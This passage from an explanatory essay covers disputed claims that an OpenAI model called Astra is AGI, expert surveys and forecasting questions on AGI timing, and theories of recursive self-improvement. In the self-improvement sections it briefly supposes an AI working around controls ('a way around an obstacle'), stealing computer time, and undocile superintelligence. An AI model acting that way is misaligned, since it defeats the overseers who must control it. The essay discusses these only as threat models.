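Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more direct, writing on social media a few days after Astra's launch that "AGI has arrived". He had already said in March that he thought it effectively had. Expansión, a Mexican business magazine, notes that he gave no definition or further evidence. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* adds that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. If he still held that view, readers could learn little about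 Astra from his announcement. He also wrote in the post that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and he called for 400,000 to come next.

Several experts disagreed with these claims, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human mental abilities. He expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This is a good objection if AGI means matching the full range of human abilities. It has little force against the Charter's definition, which covers only most economically valuable work, because few employers pay for things an eight-year-old can do.

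Gary Marcus argued on his blog that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. According to Expansión, he accepted that Astra had made significant advances in areas such as programming but thought it still fell short of conventional definitions. Johnson went further and argued that no definition is stable enough to support the claim that Astra is an AGI. Her argument is effective against anyone who treats a high benchmark score as proof, but without a stable definition it is equally hard to establish that Astra is not an AGI.

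*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that businesses which promise AGI soon usually mean something much less than the ability to do any intellectual task a human can. It warns that this misleads students, who avoid fields they expect AI to take over, and executives deciding where to invest. The criticism is fair when a company changes its definition without saying so. The Charter's standard is lower in one respect, because it covers only most work, but OpenAI set it eight years before Astra. It is more useful to ask whether Astra meets that standard, and OpenAI has not published evidence that it does.

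Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. OpenAI needs investors and customers, and Nvidia sells the processors that companies would need in a race to build better systems. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticizing claims like these. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and Nvidia's view of AI may be well informed because it sells to the companies that build it.

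The end of the AGI clause also made such statements weaker evidence. Under the October 2025 terms, a panel of experts would have reviewed a formal declaration by OpenAI, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest a poorly supported one. By September 2026, under the published terms, an OpenAI executive could welcome the AGI era without affecting anyone's rights or having to satisfy a panel.

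## Surveys and forecasting questions

Researchers also collect predictions of when AGI will arrive, mostly from people who have less to gain from the answer than OpenAI or Nvidia. Predictions range from AGI having already arrived to it arriving next century, and much of that range comes from differences in how the questions are worded.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The survey team asked in two ways when machines would overtake human workers.

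One version of the question, which 1,714 people answered, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other version, which 774 people answered, was about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions included instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

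Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches a 50% probability in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

The survey's date for full automation should not be later than its date for HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give full automation at least a 50% chance by then. Both groups answered at the same time with the same facts available, so facts about AI cannot explain the gap, which is mainly evidence of how people respond to wording.

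Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction about adoption. Only the HLMI version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Without that assumption, respondents might put full automation later, but this could explain the 69-year gap only if they thought serious disruption very likely.

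The form of the answer also affected the forecasts, even though the definition of HLMI was the same. When respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, their 50% point was 17 years away. When others gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away.

The trend across surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the wording of the questions nearly constant. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, and its forecast date for full automation of labor was already far later than its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

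| Survey taken | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before GPT-5 existed. The 2042 date therefore does not show how researchers reacted to GPT-5 or Astra. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues it sampled from.

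None of the three test systems is close to HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. "Every task" includes surgery and household wiring, and GPT-5 failed more than 98% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, none of which involved physical work. Other survey researchers have used the same initials for easier targets. For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined HLMI as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. HLMI dates from different surveys may therefore refer to different events.

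### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and build a record of accuracy. Its questions must eventually have definite answers, so its two best-known questions about AGI replace the term with lists of feats.

A user called Anthony opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. To count, a single system must be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily.

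| Requirement for "weakly general AI" | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | disputed |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | met, judging by scores alone |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | score met, training condition very hard to check |
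| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | no accepted demonstration by a system that meets the other conditions |

The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last took place in 2019. Organisers could still stage a test "of the type", but they would have to decide how closely to copy the contest. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 beat real people in the games that Jones and Bergen ran, but the interrogators mostly made small talk. Loebner judges had tested chatbots with Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too big", where the reader must work out what "it" means. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this requirement is the hardest of the four, because only this one has an opponent trying to make the system fail.

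In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But the SAT requirement also allows fewer than ten exams in the training data. Outsiders cannot confirm that a frontier model meets this limit, because developers now train on much of the internet, where old exams are easy to find, and rarely disclose their data. The limit on practice at the video game raises a similar difficulty, since a model may have read many written guides to the game.

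The four feats must also belong to one "unified" system. In the wording that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, such a system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. The rule excludes four separate programs in one package. However, a commenter in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* pointed out that someone could train GPT-5 further on exactly these tasks. The same network would then do all of them and explain itself without being any more general.

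In the harder question, about the "first general AI system", each requirement must be one that at least some humans can meet, though a typical graduate need not be able to. The wording below comes from a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and an older copy on the prediction market Manifold.

| Requirement for "general AI" | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | no accepted demonstration |
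| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware | no accepted demonstration |
| Average at least 90% on a question set covering many academic subjects | met |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt | unclear, because few developers still report it |

A forecasting question can go unresolved when its benchmark is no longer widely used. A separate Metaculus question (2022) asked how well the best AI systems would do on the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark. It was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but still had not done so in June 2026. Today's models would probably do very well on these problems, but the question can't be resolved until someone tests them.

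The older version also required at least 75% in every academic subject, which the 2026 version does not. There, a high score in one subject can make up for a low score in another, so people who forecast under the two versions were predicting slightly different events.

The older copy of the Metaculus question allows it to be settled by a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developer, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date would be the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judges recognised it later. Metaculus could therefore decide in 2028 that the first general AI dates from 2027. Greg Brockman's remarks about the AGI era do not settle the question, because he did not say that Astra could do the things on the list.

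Forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly, and not always in the same direction.

| Copy of the forecasts | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first row combines a December 2024 page for the easier question with a February 2025 page for the harder one. The March figures come from Longterm Wiki and the July figures from Metaculus. Another July reading gave August 2028 and October 2032, so the latest medians are uncertain by a year or two. Forecasters were also unsure, and in the July copy the middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

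Between December 2024 and March 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, so the event seemed no closer even though AI systems had improved greatly. A plausible reason is that the remaining obstacles have little to do with ability. A more capable model does not help if nobody stages a Loebner-style contest or checks the training data.

### "Already here" and "not until 2027"

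These forecasts seem to contradict claims that AGI already exists, since a "weakly general" system should come before a fully general one. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, compares the claim that GPT-4 was already a weak AGI with the stricter Metaculus criteria. In 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen declared OpenAI's o3 model an AGI. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats that score as a refutation of Cowen's claim, and notes that he added a day later, "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI."

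According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, the news site Cybernews conducted a poll in October 2026 of 103 people who had published on AI. In the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

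The Cybernews sample of 103 is small, but its result and AI Impacts' 2042 date could both come from people with the same views about technology, because the surveys used different definitions. Cybernews asked about a wide range of intellectual tasks, while AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, at lower cost than human labour. A person could consistently say that Astra meets the Cybernews definition, that weakly general AI will arrive in 2027, and that HLMI is sixteen years away.

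It is also hard to say which target is easier. The Metaculus questions leave out most of what people do for a living, and traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the harder question is too easy. But that question requires a system to assemble a model car, so a system that outperformed every lawyer and mathematician and could not do this would fail.

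### Asking when a panel will agree

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to avoid defining AGI by lists of feats that go out of date. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament with 169 forecasters, including 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. According to Hadshar and the institute, one question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

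FRI now uses a larger jury. It runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and in spring 2026 it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It also asked in which year this would happen, if it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition that panelists had to use. An AGI must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

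- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

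The 2050 date assumes that agreement comes before 2100. Treating the expert medians as one person's forecast gives an overall chance of 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 or 2058 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. That date is a better comparison with AI Impacts' 2042, although the targets still differ.

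A vote has advantages. The panel can reach a verdict even if every current benchmark has disappeared, and a developer cannot pass by training on a known set of questions. Panelists can also weigh evidence that nobody foresaw. A fixed written definition limits how far their judgments can drift, and the reference to professionals' performance in 2025 keeps the human standard from rising as people start to work with AI.

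FRI's question requires forecasters to predict the panel's opinions as well as technology. An expert who expects a qualifying system in 2035 but thinks most colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2040. The panel's membership may also change over the decades, and no panelist can check every non-physical occupation, so many will rely on a general impression. A footnote in FRI's article words the definition differently, referring to "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of tasks. A system better than 90% of accountants but worse than the best one would meet the main definition for accountancy but not the footnote's.

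Answers to questions about a panel's opinions are also easy to misreport. For an earlier survey, FRI asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose one of them, and FRI at first reported such answers as probabilities. It corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. Experts can expect the same percentage but disagree about the chance of a majority. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario gives it no chance of a majority, while one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and otherwise no one will, gives it a 23% chance. The question about AGI avoids this mistake because experts give the probability of a majority directly.

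### Averaging across definitions

An older survey shows why forecasters cannot simply convert a date for one milestone into a date for another. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, reports when 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI thought machines would pass a Turing test, do third-grade schoolwork, produce science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass human level.

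The experts disagreed about the order of the milestones as well as the dates, so one can't treat the definitions as earlier and later points in a single sequence. Someone who expects Nobel-quality science before a convincing conversation and someone who expects the reverse disagree about more than how fast AI will progress. They would call different machines the first AGI even if both knew exactly how AI would develop.

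Pollsters who leave AGI undefined may be averaging answers based on different definitions. If a journalist asks three experts for the chance of AGI by 2030, their answers may differ even if they agree completely about the technology, because they mean different things by AGI.

| What the expert means by AGI | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| A: converses competently on almost any subject | 100%, because such systems exist |
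| B: does most computer-based work as well as professionals | 50% |
| C: does every job, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than people | 20% |

With equal weights, the average is (100 + 50 + 20) / 3, or about 57%. The journalist reports that experts see a 57% chance of AGI by 2030, but none of the three experts assigned that probability to any event.

The 57% figure is the expected share of the three definitions that will be met by 2030, which is not a useful quantity. Assume that any system that meets C also meets B, and any that meets B also meets A. There is then a 50% chance that only A is met by 2030, a 30% chance that only A and B are met, and a 20% chance that all three are. The expected number of definitions met is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7, which is 57% of three.

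One can also calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from the words. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is about 0.246 for the average forecast. The three forecasts have variances of 0, 0.25 and 0.16, which average about 0.137. The remaining 0.109, or 44% of the total, comes from differences between the experts' answers, which in this example are entirely verbal.

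A second group of experts could produce the same figures while all using definition B. One is certain it will be met by 2030, one gives that a 50% chance and one gives it 20%. The average is again 57%, and the variance divides in the same way. These experts disagree about the world, so better evidence could bring them together. Evidence would not resolve the first group's disagreement, which is about the definition.

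Real panels show a split of similar size. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts on FRI's panel. FRI writes fairly detailed questions, so much of that disagreement is probably about the world rather than what the questions mean, but the split alone is not enough to establish this.

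The 57% average is also a poor measure of changes in the experts' views about AI. If progress slowed and the experts lowered B to 30% and C to 5%, the average would fall only to 45%, because A would stay at 100%. If instead the experts switched definitions, so that one in five used A and two in five used each of the others, the average would fall to 48% even though nobody had changed their mind about AI.

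Surveys can fix this by asking every expert about all three definitions and publishing a result for each. The first group would then agree on all three, at 100%, 50% and 20%. The second group's disagreement would still appear, but under definition B, where readers could see what it was about. An employer planning for the loss of office jobs could use the result for B and ignore the others, and no one would need to decide which definition deserved the name AGI.

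### Other faults and remedies

Differing definitions do not explain all the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing. It also separates three events that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capable system exists somewhere, businesses use it widely, and it measurably changes society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

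The review itself confuses some definitions. It states that the full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption. It also pairs the 69-year gap with a different survey's wording of HLMI, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft, and they list "conflated distinct concepts" among the errors they had to correct.

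Their larger worry is that nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI. Short-term accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Earlier research found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked, though the data were limited. AI Impacts' respondents do not fit that pattern well, since their forecast fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Prediction markets have other problems. Traders must tie up their money for years, and those with a stake in AI companies may want to influence the price. Some also distrust the judges. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader refused to bet because the outcome depended on "industry experts" agreeing, and the trader considered them biased.

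Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look, because forecasters follow the same news and read each other's work. The Metaculus medians also moved towards later dates for much of 2025.

They recommend that planners use forecasts to prepare for several possible futures rather than rely on one date. They also recommend that forecasters say whether their disagreements are about facts, theories or values, and that outsiders test the influential models. They propose forecasting intermediate steps and agreeing in advance on events that would force a change of plan, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. People can watch for either event without agreeing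 on what AGI means.

Such a question can produce feedback quickly. In the same spring survey, FRI asked its panel how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

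## Theories of self-improvement and the threshold they assume

Many people want a date for the first AGI because they expect progress to speed up sharply afterwards. A machine that could do whatever people can do could also do AI research, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If only an AGI can start this process, the theory has a serious gap, because there is no agreed threshold for AGI. Forecasters should watch for a less capable system instead if one could start it.

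### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
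2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".
5. The explosion leaves human intelligence far behind, and people never need to invent anything else.

Good said the last step holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

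Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs more support, because a machine might design better than people do and still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if people designed the first machine, and it can design something better than the best that people can design, then it can design something better than itself.

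Even so, the improvements might shrink. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series went on forever, no machine in it would be more than about 21% better than the original.

Good's threshold is also much more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and is closest to "Superhuman", the top level of Google DeepMind's scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 clearly fall short of it, and nothing published about GPT-6 Astra comes close to showing that it qualifies. Yet Good's argument relies on only one of the many intellectual activities the threshold covers, machine design. It would apply equally to a machine that was brilliant at designing AI systems but bad at writing poetry.

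Good's earlier versions of the argument assumed a lower threshold. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to design an even better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then, for a little more, a "baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By 1965, Good had raised the threshold to a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, which is far beyond an educated Newton, but his reasoning had hardly changed.

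Good did not think human level was a natural stopping point. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that the machine could probably be ultraintelligent for double the cost, but he gave no calculation to support this.

### Seed AI and the crossover point

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" as an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. For self-improvement to start, it would have to be good enough at AI design for its changes to make it better at AI design. It would not have to match people at everything when its makers first ran it.

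Chalmers agrees that self-improvement could in principle begin below human level. He adds that humans are the clearest case of a system that can create something more intelligent than itself, and that it is not obvious that less intelligent systems can do so.

Nick Bostrom proposed a different milestone in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the formula behind it:

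rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement takes. Bostrom's crossover is the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

Suppose people supply 100 units of effort a month and recalcitrance stays the same. Progress is 1.2 times as fast as people could manage alone when the system supplies 20 units, and twice as fast at the crossover, when the system also supplies 100. The crossover matters because the system's share keeps rising, so its own improvement increasingly determines the pace, although progress does not suddenly jump at that point.

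This test doesn't require a definition of AGI, but it has other problems. If a researcher has an idea and an AI writes the code, and the project would have failed without either, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. The crossover also depends on the number of human researchers, so a company could reach it early by dismissing half of them, without improving its AI.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

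In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the main uncertainty was the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its mental work to get faster computers, more of them, or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work that it can reinvest in the same way. The outcome depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

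If k stayed fixed in AI development, one unit of improvement would lead to k further units, then k², and so on. With k at 0.9, the total would never exceed 10 units. At 0.99 it would never exceed 100, and at 1.01 it would grow without limit. There is therefore a real threshold at k = 1, but it applies to the whole process of development. The AI that pushes k from 0.99 to 1.01 may be barely better than its predecessor, and no test of its general abilities would identify it as the one that crossed the threshold.

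The speed of growth also depends on delays. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile arrived late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories would grow slowly, as Fermi's pile did, while one that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, can reinvest much sooner.

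Yudkowsky set out three possibilities:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up along with it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short. One system improves itself far beyond human ability before anyone else catches up.

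He warned that he was not arguing by analogy. Uranium does nothing to get around a control rod, whereas an AI might look for a way around an obstacle. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when the pile would become self-sustaining, and nobody understands intelligence that well.

### Chalmers's restatement

Chalmers first states the argument in terms of intelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will probably come within centuries, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that, unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban.

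He does not need a sharp boundary for AI+. If there isn't one, he says, the series can start with any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. This answers the sorites problem. Someone who doubts that intelligence is a single measurable thing has a deeper objection, and for that reader he restates the argument without it. The restatement requires three things:

- a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning one where a system with more of it is also proportionately better at creating systems that have it;
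- the ability of people to create a system with more of G than they have themselves;
- a capacity H that people care about, which rises when G rises far enough.

G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Suppose human programmers score 100 and can create a system that scores 110, which is 1.1 times their own score. By the first condition, that system can create one that scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121, the next can reach 133, and so on. After 49 generations the score is more than 100 times the human one, and H rises with it.

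The restatement removes AGI from the argument, because its conclusion follows from premises that don't involve general intelligence. It also explains why some impressive abilities don't lead to an explosion. Deep Blue's skill at chess did not make it better at building chess computers, so chess is not self-amplifying.

The restatement still depends on the hardest assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis when he applies it to intelligence. The assumption is part of the definition of "self-amplifying", and whether programming ability is self-amplifying is an empirical question.

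The answer can also depend on the scale. Replacing the scores 100, 110 and 121 with their logarithms gives 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The first step is now a 2.07% rise and the second a 2.03% rise, so the capacity no longer counts as self-amplifying, although the programmers and machines are the same. Chalmers acknowledges this problem for intelligence and asks for a scale that fits people's intuitions. A natural unit of programming ability is no easier to find.

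A narrow G may also not be enough. People who build AI systems also choose which experiments to run, interpret confusing results and decide how to divide scarce computing power. A capacity that covers all of this would be fairly broad, though narrower than most definitions of AGI require. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires an AGI to judge musical pitch, and the harder Metaculus question requires it to assemble a model Ferrari, but an AI researcher doesn't need to do either.

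The comparison with "human programmers" also assumes that outperforming individual programmers is enough. Thousands of people, with many computers, build a frontier model. A system that programs better than any one of them may not outperform the whole group, so it may be unable to build its own successor alone. Running many copies could make up for this, but then the number of copies matters as well as the ability of each.

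The link to H is the weakest part. Systems with jagged profiles show that one ability can improve much faster than another, so an explosion in programming might do little for scientific or political judgment. Chalmers replies that a system with a high G need not have H itself, as long as it can build another system that does. He considers the strength of such links an open question. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his article, still defines an intelligence explosion in terms of intelligence, so the restatement is best seen as a fallback for readers who reject the concept of intelligence.

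### A simple growth model

Economists use a standard equation for research that makes the same point with fewer assumptions about minds. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the amount of research effort going into improving it. Then:

percentage growth rate of S = S^(−b) × R^a, up to a constant

The number b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. The number a measures how strongly the growth rate responds to extra effort. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if a is less than 1, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate each other's work.

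While people supply the effort, R rises only as fast as companies can hire. If b is above zero, growth slows unless they keep hiring. But if AI systems supply all the effort, better software means more research from the same chips. If R is proportional to S, replacing R with S in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to S^(a − b). Growth speeds up if a is greater than b, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if a is smaller.

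The table below assumes that a is 1 and that the first doubling of S takes 12 months.

| Value of b | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that S would become infinite after about 41 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then. Bostrom's book contains a similar model. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

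The formula describes percentage growth in S. If its left side were the absolute increase in S instead, the yearly increase would still get larger whenever a was greater than b, but the percentage growth rate would rise only if a exceeded b by more than 1.

The equation depends on when AI effort can replace human effort in AI research. It has no term for AGI, breadth, consciousness or performance relative to typical adults. A system that met a strict economic definition of AGI, such as HLMI, could replace human AI researchers, because AI research is one of the tasks the definition covers. A system that failed most definitions of AGI might also replace them all, while one that met a looser definition, such as conversing competently on almost any subject, might be unable to replace any.

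### Automating part of the work

R is proportional to S only if AI does all the research. Before that, people do part of it, and their part limits the total speed. Computer engineers have a formula for this, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only some of it runs faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of that work at ten times the speed. The AI's part then takes 8 days and people still need 20 for the rest, so the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 100/28, or about 3.6.

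| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

At 50% automation, the AI's speed hardly matters, because people still need half the original time. In the last row, the benefit of automating the final 1% of the work depends on that speed. It is small if AI is ten times faster than people, but if AI is a thousand times faster, research becomes eleven times as fast as it was at 99% automation. So something like a sharp threshold can appear at full automation, but only if AI is already extremely fast at everything else when it takes over the last task.

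The f in the formula is a share of time, so an AI that handles nine tasks out of ten has automated only half the work if the tenth takes as long as the other nine combined. Time spent waiting for experiments to finish counts as unautomated unless AI can shorten it. The formula leaves out a good deal, including any new work created by the need to check the AI's output.

The formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes people wait while the AI works. If the team in the example starts another project during those 8 days, it can finish one every 20 days, a speed-up of 5 instead of 3.6. AI might also run experiments that nobody would have paid people to do, adding to the amount of research as well as speeding it up.

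Faster research does not mean equally faster progress either. In the growth model, if a is 0.5, multiplying the effort by 3.6 multiplies the growth rate by only 1.9. Finally, the formula describes a single moment, so it cannot be used to predict how soon f and s will rise. The argument for self-improvement depends on better AI raising both.

### Sudden or gradual

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008 about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an outcome they nicknamed "foom". They disagreed about how fast this would happen and about whether one system would cross a threshold that left all the others behind.

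Yudkowsky expects the growth of a self-improving AI to be much steeper than any in human history. He argues that mental ability does not seem to have become drastically harder to improve as humans evolved, since evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to reach *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

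Yudkowsky attributes the gradual view roughly to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, progress comes from a whole economy of people and firms, and any one AI contributes only a tiny part. The first AIs are expensive and do little of the world's mental work, then become cheaper and do more. Gradual change could still be fast. Hanson has predicted that the world economy, which now takes decades to double, could eventually do so in between a month and a year.

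Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the gradual view a testable form in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that someone would probably build an AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone built one that is extremely good at it. Companies would put the weaker one to work straight away, so the world would already be changing fast when the stronger one arrived.

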